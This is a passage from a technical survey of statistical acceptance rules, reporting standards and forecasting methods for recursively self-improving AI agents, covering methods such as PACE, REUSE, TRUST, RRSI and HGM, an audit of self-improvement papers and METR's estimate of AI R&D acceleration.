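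The same problem appears in experiments. In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), small Qwen models answered school mathematics questions while another model proposed edits to their instructions. The starting instructions contained one harmful sentence, so exactly one large improvement was available. A greedy rule found it but also accepted false improvements, edits that brought no gain on 120 separate questions. These made up 33% of accepted edits when the rule used 20 questions, and 42% when it used 40 or 80. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models answered with some randomness. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model lost about 5 points of accuracy.

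### A margin, an error budget and fresh tasks

One remedy is to require a larger lead. The table shows the lead that keeps the risk of accepting a useless edit at or below a chosen level, and the improvements the system would miss as a result.

| Rule | Lead needed on 20 tasks | Lead needed on 60 tasks | Chance that any of ten useless edits passes, 60 tasks | True gain that passes 80% of the time, 60 tasks |
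|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead | 1 task | 1 task | Over 99% | 6 points |
| 5% risk per edit | 4 tasks | 7 tasks | 32% | 16 points |
| 5% risk over all ten edits | 6 tasks | 10 tasks | 5% | 21 points |

The last row uses an error budget. The chance of making any false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the chances in each round, so ten tests at 0.5% each keep the total below 5%. A system that doesn't know how many rounds it will run can spend less and less on each test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give one such schedule:

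error level of test k = δ / (k(k + 1))

Here δ is the upper limit on the sum of all the tests' significance levels, however long the run lasts. With δ = 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5% and the tenth about 0.05%.

A margin and a budget guard against luck, but not against edits that fit the particular tasks used to choose them. Wu and colleagues therefore separate searching from confirming. The system may screen candidates on development tasks as often as it likes. It then freezes the child, the parent and the scoring method, and sets aside an error level for the test, before running both agents on fresh tasks. It accepts the child if the result passes at that level, and counts the error level as used even if the child fails. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every change accepted in the whole run is a true improvement on the population from which the fresh tasks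 come, but not that the system will accept any changes.

The difficulty is the number of tasks. For a general test that works with any scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a sufficient number:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

where μ is the true gain, α the error level and β the chance of missing the gain. An 80% chance of accepting a 5-point gain takes about 8,100 tasks at the first test and 13,100 at the tenth. A paired test is much cheaper because it takes account of how rarely the agents disagree. With disagreement on 22.5% of tasks, it needs about 700 and 1,600. Even so, a single test would use up more than the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

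ZayxShawn's own rule, PACE, runs fewer tasks by stopping early. It works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the child at every task where the two versions disagree. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The rule accepts the child as soon as the stake reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the child is no better than the parent. Reaching 20 takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins with one loss.

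In the experiment with one large improvement, worth more than 50 points, PACE accepted only that improvement and, on one model, used about 18% fewer question attempts than the greedy rule. But when the available gain was only about 18 points, PACE kept 14 of them and the greedy rule kept all 18. On 20 coding tasks, where two runs of an unchanged agent typically get different results on four or five, PACE could hardly ever collect eight wins. Its 5% limit on false acceptances also applies to each edit separately, so the risk of at least one false acceptance over ten useless edits could be as high as 40%.

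### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Fresh tasks are scarce, so statisticians have looked for ways to reuse old ones safely. The risk of reuse depends on how much information the search gets about the old tasks, so two methods from 2015 limit that information.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) divides the data into a development set, which the search may use freely, and a holdout set, which it can access only through a program called Thresholdout. For each new candidate, Thresholdout compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns only the development score, so the search learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, the candidate has probably overfitted, and Thresholdout returns the holdout score with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times. The threshold is also slightly random,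 which stops the search from working out the holdout results bit by bit.

With high probability, all the answers to m questions are then within τ of the truth, even if each question depends on earlier answers. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic terms, the holdout needs about

√B × ln(m) / τ² tasks

The accuracy of the answers matters much more than the total number of questions, which has little effect because only its logarithm appears in the expression. Even for 80 candidates, answers within 5 points and a single case of overfitting, the expression gives about 1,750 tasks.

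Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for public leaderboards. It publishes a new best score only if it beats the last published one by at least a fixed step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. With a step of 5 points, the published score can change at most 20 times, however many agents compete, so contestants can't exploit tiny fluctuations. After k submissions on n tasks, the gap between the published best score and the true score of the best submission is, with high probability, at most about

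(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

times a constant. For 80 agents, this gives 7 points with 50,000 tasks but 52 points with 60, which is no useful guarantee at all. The bound covers the worst case, and actual errors are usually much smaller.

Both guarantees also require that the published answers be the search's only source of information about the protected tasks. Neither would apply to DGM's search tasks, because o1 reads the logs and private tests.

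### Accept or reject, and nothing else

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) restricts the feedback further. Its method, REUSE, tests every candidate on one fixed set of tasks but gives the search only its decision to accept or reject each one. The tasks must be a random sample not used in earlier development.

Because the search learns only these decisions, the researchers can count everything it could have learned. Suppose that it proposes K candidates per round and has had p accepted in the first t − 1 rounds. There are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose the successful rounds and K^p ways to choose the winners. Each possible history leads to particular new candidates, and REUSE reserves part of the error budget for all of them:

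error level = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

It uses half of this level for a paired test of whether the candidate is better, and the other half for a lower bound on how much better. With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change is a true improvement and the lower bounds add up to no more than the true total gain.

This guarantee covers lucky scores, repeated testing and the reuse of tasks, but the evidence required rises quickly. With α = 5% and one candidate per round, a child with no losses to its parent needs eight wins in the first round and, after two acceptances, 21 in the tenth. Sun and colleagues estimate that with 500 tasks and disagreement on 22.5% of them, the smallest gain their test can reliably detect would be about 7 points in the first round and 11 in the tenth.

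The researchers tested REUSE on a search that adjusted the settings of a program for classifying forest land. They ran the search 30 times, each with 200 rounds and up to eight candidates per round. The table gives the results with 2,000 reused examples. An acceptance counts as false if accuracy on 50,000 separate examples didn't rise.

| Rule | Accepted per run | False, out of all accepted | True gain |
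|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.0 | 75 of 390 | 7.0 points |
| Greedy, with DGM's way of choosing parents | 6.4 | 34 of 193 | 3.9 points |
| Error budget split equally over 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 of 38 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 of 97 | 7.0 points |

REUSE eliminated false acceptances without losing accuracy, but it had the help of a draft that it first improved on 20,000 development examples. In a follow-up experiment, it used the protected test only about four times per run. A variant that had no such draft and tested one candidate in every round accepted just one change per run. The greedy rule accepted more than ten real improvements per run, so the variant must have missed many.

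The greedy rule's 75 mistakes also did little harm here. Its final accuracy matched that of REUSE, and its score on the reused examples overstated its gain by only 0.4 points. The harmful changes the rule accepts are usually small when it tests on 2,000 examples, but they could be much larger with 60 coding tasks.

### A limit on the share of bad updates

A single bad update may not matter much if the rest are good. Gao and colleagues therefore limit the expected share of bad updates among those accepted, instead of the chance of accepting even one. In their method, TRUST, an update is bad if it lowers the true score by at least a chosen tolerance. TRUST can accept updates more easily because it allows some bad ones and doesn't count small losses as bad.

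TRUST sets the error level in each round as follows:

error level = fraction spent × remaining budget × (updates accepted so far + 1)

The experiments used a budget of 30% over 30 rounds. If TRUST spends the budget evenly, the test's level is 1% at the start and 4% after three acceptances. Each acceptance loosens the test because a single mistake is then a smaller share of the accepted updates. A language model can move some of the budget towards promising updates before it sees the new results, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

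The test is a more flexible version of PACE's betting. TRUST runs both agents on examples drawn from a fixed pool of 200 and accepts the update when the accumulated evidence reaches 1 divided by the error level. It requires stronger evidence when an example is likely to have appeared in an earlier test.

This correction assumes that, with the chosen settings, an update that lowers the true score by 10 points will still appear, on average, to lower it by at least 8 on reused examples. That assumption is hard to check, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating the right correction from data. Even if it holds, the correction guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates lower the true score by 10 points or more. Smaller losses could accumulate without violating that guarantee. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work on updating medical prediction models had studied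 this danger, called bio-creep.

The measured results were much better than the guarantee. Across three benchmarks and two models, with five runs each, these were the averages:

| Rule | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Real improvements accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 points |

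TRUST rejected about 86% of the real improvements and still finished with the highest average gain. A few large early changes probably brought most of the progress, and several proposals may have fixed the same problem. TRUST's lead over the greedy rule is only about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are independent, so the evidence that it accepts fewer bad updates is much stronger than the evidence that it produces a better final agent.

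Gao and colleagues also tested two versions of Wu and colleagues' rule. One accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all its runs. They may have accepted so few because, by the sample-size formula, an update needs a gain of about 32 points to pass the first test with 200 tasks and a 5% budget.

### RRSI

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) places practical limits on how an agent's scaffold can change in response to its scores, but offers no formal guarantee. A new version may combine up to three or four edits in the early rounds but only one at the end, to make it clearer which edit caused a gain. A language model reads the changed code before the new version is scored and rejects edits that mention particular tasks or answers.

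For the acceptance rule, the researchers first run the unchanged agent several times to measure a noise band. A candidate's score may not fall below the best score so far by more than this band. If its gain over the current agent is larger than the band, it must also satisfy

relative increase in tokens ≤ base allowance + rate × gain

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the allowance was 10%, plus 25% for each additional success in 178 attempts. If the gain is within the band, the rule gives credit for lower cost and for trying a new kind of component. In some settings, it also gives credit for the small gain.

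The noise band on this benchmark was three successful attempts, or 1.7 points, which looks too narrow. If an agent succeeds about three quarters of the time and has typical noise, a useless edit would gain more than 1.7 points about one time in four. The cost limit and the code review therefore have to stop many edits that the band lets through. The rule can also reject real improvements. In the first round it rejected a version that gained 1.69 points and used 26% more tokens, because the gain was just inside the band.

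In the main experiment on legal work, RRSI accepted four of 32 candidates over 20 rounds. Xia and colleagues then tested the final agents on three other benchmarks of office and professional work:

| Version | Search tasks | Average on three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| No limits | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
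| Limits on acceptance only | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The version that scored lowest on the search tasks after evolution scored highest on the other benchmarks. A second complete run of RRSI averaged 43.7 on those benchmarks, so its 2.6-point lead over the version without acceptance limits probably isn't just luck. But two runs are very few, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the 28 rejected candidates were real improvements.

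### How HGM pools results across a family

HGM takes a different approach to noisy scores. It has no test that a child must pass, but shifts its effort towards families of agents that do well. A family, which Wang and colleagues call a clade, consists of an agent and all its descendants. Its score is

family score = tasks solved by all members / tasks attempted by all members

To choose a parent, HGM uses Thompson sampling, a method that favours the best-looking option but keeps giving uncertain ones a chance. For each family with s successes and f failures, it draws a random number from the distribution

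Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f))

and modifies the agent whose family draws the highest number. A Beta distribution describes an uncertain success rate, and it gets narrower as results accumulate. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so the choice becomes less random towards the end. At the start, a family with two successes in five attempts would beat one with 30 in 60 about a third of the time. With a tenth of the budget left, it would do so about one time in eight.

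HGM chooses which agent to test in the same way, but from each agent's own results. It creates a new agent only when the number of attempts, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 attempts, that allows about 55 agents with an average of 15 attempts each. For the final choice, HGM ranks agents by a cautious estimate, the 1st percentile of each agent's plausible success rates, which favours agents with more evidence. An agent that solved 36 of 60 tasks would therefore rank slightly above one that solved 8 of 10.

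Pooling reduces evaluation noise from about 10.6 points for one agent on ten tasks to 3.4 points for a family of ten such agents. The new attempts are also unbiased, so they dilute an early lucky result. Wang and colleagues compared each measure with the best score later found among an agent's descendants, giving more weight to agents with more data. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for the family score, 0.44 for SICA's measure and 0.28 for DGM's. Without the weights, the family score's lead was small, at 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41. The best score among descendants also contains luck and tends to be higher in larger families, so these correlations only approximate how well each measure predicts an agent's true potential.

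But pooling doesn't remove bias. The family score measures its members' average ability, with more weight on those that HGM tested more often. It can be too low for an excellent agent with weak relatives, or too high for a weak agent with one strong child. Choosing the family with the highest score also brings back some selection bias, though less than choosing a single agent would. If every member attempts the same 60 tasks, pooling can't correct for unrepresentative tasks or for edits that suit only those tasks.

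### When a strict rule costs more than it saves

Whether a strict rule is worthwhile depends on how good the proposed edits are. Suppose each edit either raises or lowers the score by 3 points, and a system tests ten of them in turn on 60 tasks. The table compares the greedy rule with one that requires a lead of seven tasks.

| Share of edits that help | Average true change, greedy rule | Average true change, seven-task lead |
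|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5.6 points | +1.3 points |
| 30% | +0.2 points | +0.7 points |
| 10% | −5.2 points | 0.0 points |

If half the edits help, the greedy rule does much better than the strict one despite its many mistakes. If only a tenth help, the greedy rule makes the agent steadily worse, while the strict rule leaves it almost unchanged. The quality of the edits can also change during a run. Easy improvements tend to come first, so a system might start with a loose rule and tighten it later.

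Designers of archives also object to strict rules because an edit can lower the score now but make a later improvement possible, for example by adding a tool that the agent doesn't yet use well. No test of the child against its parent can detect this value, however many tasks it uses. Two ancestors of DGM's best agent scored below their parents, so a strict rule would have ended the lineage that led to it.

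Keeping weak agents also uses up part of the search's budget. In the land-classification experiment, choosing parents as DGM does gave only 3.9 points, compared with 7.0 for always modifying the current agent. That search only adjusted a few settings, so there was little benefit in going through weaker versions to reach better ones. Doing so may help more when an agent rewrites its own tools.

A system can keep weak agents as possible parents and require strong evidence only before it declares an agent better or puts it to use. Testing for a large overall gain could require relatively few tasks. If DGM's 30-point rise carried over to new tasks, a few dozen of them would usually be enough to confirm that its final agent was better than its first.

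## What should a run report to be useful to forecasters?

To use a self-improvement curve, a forecaster needs to know how large the gain is, how long it took, whether progress is slowing, and how much all of these vary between search runs. Current papers report only some of this. SICA's and DGM's SWE-bench curves each come from one run, Hyperagents has five runs per method, and Ren and colleagues give final scores for three ELITE runs but a curve for only one of them. Forecasting future gains requires repeatedly scoring early, middle and late agents from several runs on held-out tasks, and none of these experiments does this.

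The rate is hard to compare across runs because iterations vary in length. DGM's original run took about four hours per iteration. In the ELITE comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DGM attempted a modification every 1.7 hours and HGM every 16 minutes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical analysis of feedback loops in AI research, finds that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Forecasters therefore need to know whether the trips are getting shorter, which a curve plotted against iterations can't show.

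### An audit of 114 studies

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, measured how often researchers report the evidence their claims need. They searched arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement", or a close variant, in the title or abstract. There were 173 by 17 October 2026, 106 of them posted since the start of September. They audited the 114 in which researchers ran an improvement loop and reported an experiment on it. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving.

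A language model helped classify the studies and made many mistakes. It gave too much credit for held-out tests and often missed null controls and tests during the run. When a person independently classified a random sample, the person and the model disagreed on 177 points, and a third reader sided with the person on 174. The table therefore shows results for the 90 studies beside results for the 29 human-checked studies, which were drawn from all 114.

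| What the study reports | 90 studies | 29 human-checked studies |
|---|---|---|
| Some test of the final system beyond the development tasks, even if the separation is partial or unclear | 90% | 83% |
| A test on tasks that played no part in any selection | 60% | 41% |
| Tests beyond the development tasks at several points during the run, even if the separation is partial | 43% | 45% |
| A comparison with another method on the same budget | 37% | 34% |
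| At least two complete runs, each with a test beyond the development tasks | 22% | 14% |
| A null control, such as a run with shuffled feedback | 19% | 28% |
| An acceptance rule that allows for noise | 19% | 14% |

The percentages from the small sample are rough. For example, the 14% for repeated runs has a 95% interval from 5% to 31%. But both columns show that researchers test the final system much more often than they repeat the search. Of the 90 studies, 73% report a single run or don't give the number of runs, and only six combine tests during the run, repeated runs and an equal-budget comparison.

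The audit counts only what papers report, so some researchers may have run controls they left out. It also misses work on self-improvement that doesn't use the phrase. Chen and colleagues therefore checked 20 well-known works, including DGM and Hyperagents, and found a similar pattern, with 95% testing the final system at least partly on held-out tasks and 25% testing repeated runs.

### A better agent or a better improver?

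A high final score on held-out tasks is evidence that the final agent is better at those kinds of tasks, but not that the system has become better at improving itself, which is what makes self-improvement recursive. Chen and colleagues use "improver" to mean whatever proposes and writes the changes. In DGM, the agent writes the changes to its own code, so the agent and the improver change together.

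This makes the size of successive gains hard to interpret. Suppose one agent has a broken editing tool that any improver could fix for a gain of 20 points, and another has no obvious weakness, so any improver would gain only 2. A run that happened to reach the второй agent first would show accelerating gains even if the improver's skill never changed. Gains can also shrink while the improver gets better, if only hard problems are left. Chen and colleagues prove that if every agent comes with exactly one improver, no number of repeated runs can separate the improver's skill from how easy the agent is to improve.

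A swap test can separate them. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting agent and budget, then compare the resulting agents. For DGM, the first and final agents could each write modifications to the first agent. Of the 90 studies, 26 claim a better improver, and 23 of those report some related comparison, nearly always with a favourable result. Only four ran a swap test with identical starting points and equal budgets.

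The few results are mixed. In MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original one added 4.9. In STOP, an early system from 2023, the self-improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with two weaker models. Srikanth and colleagues ran the test three times each with an agent that AIDE² had discovered and one that people had designed. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

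DGM's fixed-improver experiment tests whether a run ends with a better agent when the improver is allowed to change. The searches with fixed and changing improvers soon work on different agents, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the improver's skill. Showing that improvement compounds would require several swap tests over the course of a run, with the later improver's advantage growing each time.

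### A reporting standard

Chen and colleagues propose a standard that specifies what evidence each claim requires. The version below applies to coding agents with a fixed base model and adds the information forecasters need.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every search run, including failures | If runs vary by 5 points, the best of three is on average 4.2 points above the method's true average |
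| The result of every archived agent on every task | Others can compare agents task by task and look for tasks that no agent solves |
| The number of agents scored, and on how many tasks | The winner's expected luck depends on both |
| Scores of the first and final agents on held-out tasks | The gain on the search tasks may not carry over |
| Repeated scores for the first, middle and final agents | One score per agent is too noisy to show a change of pace |
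| A control with a fixed improver and the same budget, and a swap test if the claim is about the improver | The search might have done as well without changing its improver |
| An estimated ceiling | A curve can flatten because the benchmark has run out of solvable tasks |
| Rules for stopping and for choosing the final agent, set in advance | Stopping at a high point adds selection bias |
| Time, cost and human repairs | The rate of progress depends on all three |

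The audit contains examples of what goes wrong when researchers leave these out. In a system called Athanor, a winning candidate's first score was higher than the average of its later scores in 19 of 23 cases. The Mendel Gödel Machine gained over 40 points on the Polyglot tasks used in its search, but its scaffold gained only 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which the search had not used. In a robotics experiment, the system kept passing tests for 123 rounds but never succeeded at its target task, and people made about two repairs for every skill it accepted.

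Scores from the middle of a run can show a slowdown that isn't visible in the scores used for the search. ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart recordings, cut its error rate on the development data from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the average gains were 13.07 points, then 3.01, then 0.38. A forecaster with only the first and final benchmark scores would have seen a gain of about 16 points and no sign that improvement had nearly stopped.

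Results for individual tasks are useful even when the overall gain is clear. Ren and colleagues break down one ELITE run by software project. The final agent improved on eight of 11 projects, tied on two and did worse on one, so the gain didn't come from a single project.

A report should state the run's stopping rule, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a team checks its held-out score at ten points during a run, with one pass over 200 tasks each time, and treats the highest-scoring point as the end of the run. Even if the agent isn't improving at all, the final score will be 3.7 points too high on average. The tasks are no longer held out, because the team has used them to choose the agent.

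### A filled-in report

Here is a complete report for an invented experiment.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Search runs | Five started, five reported |
| Length, time and cost | 80 iterations, six days and $150 per run |
| Agents scored | 38 to 45 per run, each on 60 search tasks |
| Held-out tasks | 200, from projects that the search tasks don't cover |
| Agents tested | The starting agent and the leader on the search tasks at iterations 40 and 80 |
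| Repeated scores | 25 passes for the starting agent, five for each of the others |
| Fixed-improver control | Five runs with an average gain of 9 points and a standard deviation of 2.1 |
| Estimated ceiling | 85%, because engineers found 30 of the held-out tasks faulty |
| Stopping rule | Stop at iteration 80, whatever the scores |
| Human repairs | None |
| Public data | Every agent's result on every task |

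The scores on the held-out tasks were:

| Run | Start | Iteration 40 | Iteration 80 | Gain, 0 to 40 | Gain, 40 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 41% | 47% | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | 30% | 43% | 48% | 13 | 5 |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 43% | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 30% | 42% | 49% | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | 30% | 39% | 38% | 9 | −1 |
| Average | 30% | 41% | 45% | 11 | 4 |

The average gain is 15 points, 6 more than with a fixed improver. The 95% interval for that advantage runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points, so changing the improver probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

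Every run also gained less in its second half than in its first, by 7 points on average, with an interval from about 4 to 10 points on these tasks. The scores are far below the estimated ceiling of 85%, so faulty tasks don't explain the slowdown. A single run with one score per agent could not have established that progress slowed.

### From five runs to a forecast

A hierarchical model is a statistical model that treats variation at several levels separately. For the gains between iterations 40 and 80, a simple version has two equations:

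measured gain of a run = true gain of that run + evaluation noise

true gain of a run = average gain of the method + difference between runs

The five measured gains have a variance of 10 (a standard deviation of 3.2 points). With five passes per agent, typical evaluation noise accounts for 1.5² = 2.25 of that variance. The remaining 7.75 reflects real differences between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

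The model shrinks each run's result towards the average, as the correction for a winner's score does, here by 2.25/10, or 22.5%, of the distance. Run 4's gain of 7 points becomes a gain of 6.3. Run 5's loss of 1 point becomes a gain of 0.1, so run 5 probably stopped improving rather than got worse.

To forecast a new run, the model adds up what could make its gain differ from 4 points:

| Source of uncertainty | Variance |
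|---|---|
| Real differences between runs | 7.75 |
| The average comes from only five runs (10/5) | 2.0 |
| The held-out tasks are only a sample | 2.0 |
| Total | 11.75 |

The figure for the tasks assumes that the true gain varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, which a forecaster could check against the published results for each task. The total corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With five runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, so the forecast for a new run's gain between iterations 40 and 80 is 4 ± 9.5 points, or −5.5 to 13.5.

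Forecasting iterations 80 to 120 also requires an assumption about the pace of improvement. If each run kept its second-half pace, the same interval would apply. If gains shrank again by the same factor, from 11 to 4 and then to 1.5, the interval would be about −2 to 5 points. A forecaster who thought both equally likely would expect a gain of about 3 points, with an interval from −4 to 11. That is wide, but neither assumption's interval includes another 15-point rise.

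Run 5 was the least successful, and leaving it out as a failure would have made the forecast look better and more certain. The expected gain at a steady pace would have risen from 4 points to 5.3, and the interval would have narrowed from 19 points wide to 12.

A forecaster who saw only run 4 would know that it gained 7 points but not how much runs vary. The usual solution is to estimate the spread between runs from similar systems, by adding a level to the model for differences between systems. If earlier experiments had already established the spread, the multiplier would fall to 1.96, and the interval from all five runs would be 13 points wide instead of 19. So a paper that reports all its runs also helps forecasters interpret other systems that were run only once or twice.

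The statistical model can't make up for missing kinds of evidence. It assumes that gains follow a normal distribution, and five runs are too few to test that well. If runs sometimes collapse completely, as some Hyperagents runs did, a forecaster should estimate the chance of collapse separately from the gain of the runs that work. All five runs also share a base model, so the interval applies only to that base model.

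### What would ten runs cost?

An obvious objection to this standard is that few academic groups could afford the repeated runs it needs for error bars. Ten copies of DGM's original SWE-bench run, at $22,000 and two weeks each, would cost $220,000 and take 20 weeks if run one after another.

Prices have fallen enough to weaken this objection. Ren and colleagues ran DGM with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for about $45 in 43 hours, and with Qwen-3.7-Plus for about $125 in 48 hours. Ten runs would cost about $450 with DeepSeek or $1,250 with Qwen. They would take 18 to 20 days one after another, or about two days on ten machines.

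But these searches were shorter than the original. Ren and colleagues stopped DGM after about 800 task attempts to match HGM's budget, whereas the original made about 2,850 in its first two scoring stages alone. At the reported rate, the DeepSeek run attempted about 25 modifications instead of 80, so it can't show what happens late in a long search. If cost and time grew in proportion to the number of modifications, 80 would cost about $144 and take almost six days.

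Careful scoring would then cost about as much as the search. The DeepSeek run cost less than 6 cents per task attempt, including the modifications. Ten runs of 80 modifications would cost $1,440. Scoring their first, middle and final agents as in the invented report would take 25,000 attempts and cost about $1,400. The total is under $3,000, about an eighth of the price of DGM's single original run. Adding a fixed-improver control would roughly double that total.

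In the invented example, ten runs would narrow the forecast for a new run only from 19 points wide to 15, because real differences between runs would remain. They would improve the estimate of the method's average gain proportionally more, cutting its margin of error from 5.6 points to 3.9.

Results from cheap models may not hold for stronger ones. A scaffold can help a weak model by fixing a problem that a stronger model doesn't have, as DGM's Polyglot results with Claude suggest. ELITE's curve also differed in shape between Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek. Stronger models might have better ideas late in a search, or their results might vary more between runs because a run depends on one rare idea. A sensible compromise would be to measure the spread and run the controls with a cheap model, then repeat the main search two or three times with a strong one. Even that wouldn't test what happens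 when AI systems help to train their successors, because the base model's weights never change in these experiments.

### How forecasters argue now

The current debate about AI self-improvement mostly uses broader measures than DGM's curve, but it runs into many of the same problems. Naam (2026), a technologist and science-fiction writer, makes the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He reads the data as showing that progress isn't running away, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that new ideas get harder to find.

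In a simple model of a self-improvement loop, each improvement makes possible another one r times as large. If r is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − r) times the original improvement. A loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach r = 1 has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so feedback would add only 11% to 25% to the original gain. If r were 1 or more, successive improvements would not get smaller. Swap tests could help estimate r because they measure how much better an improved system is at making improvements, but there have been too few so far.

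One objection to such arguments is that a straight line on a benchmark can hide acceleration if later points are harder to gain, or matter more for research, than earlier ones. Forecasters who expect faster progress also have difficulty choosing what to measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automating a company's programming, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

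The choice of data points also matters. Mowshowitz observes that the scores of public models alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that they no longer fit this pattern once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Progress can therefore look steady to outsiders while it speeds up inside a company. The host of the blog that published Naam's essay suggests that whether AI "explodes" may matter less than the debate assumes, because AI is already improving so fast.

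In November, two months after Naam wrote, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added evidence that outsiders hadn't had. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled comes mainly from the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

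That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is an artefact.

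METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. That share is a judgement, because METR had no comparable company that did the same research without AI. A company's history is like a single search run without a control. Readers also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Still, the assessment weakens Naam's claim that acceleration isn't visible. It doesn't refute his argument about the loop, because AI can speed up research considerably without the speed-up sustaining itself.

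The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply in response. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call METR's report their biggest single source of evidence and infer from it that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Before, even the member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance before 2029.

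They use several methods, most of which don't depend on a self-improvement model. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when it keeps only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate. It gives a later date when the histories must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because the acceleration is then less steep. The methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but several depend on data from one company.

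The forecast is sensitive to the speed-up it starts from. If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, an overall figure of 1.9 implies that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. The 1.4 from all companies' models implies 1.3, and the full range of 1.1 to 2.9 implies anything from 1.1 to 2.5. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November below 4%. If the measurement is accurate, it is strong evidence against the old model. But a surprising measurement is more likely than an expected one to be partly error, so a forecaster who trusted the old model at all should use a speed-up somewhat below 1.7. The size of that reduction depends largely on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.
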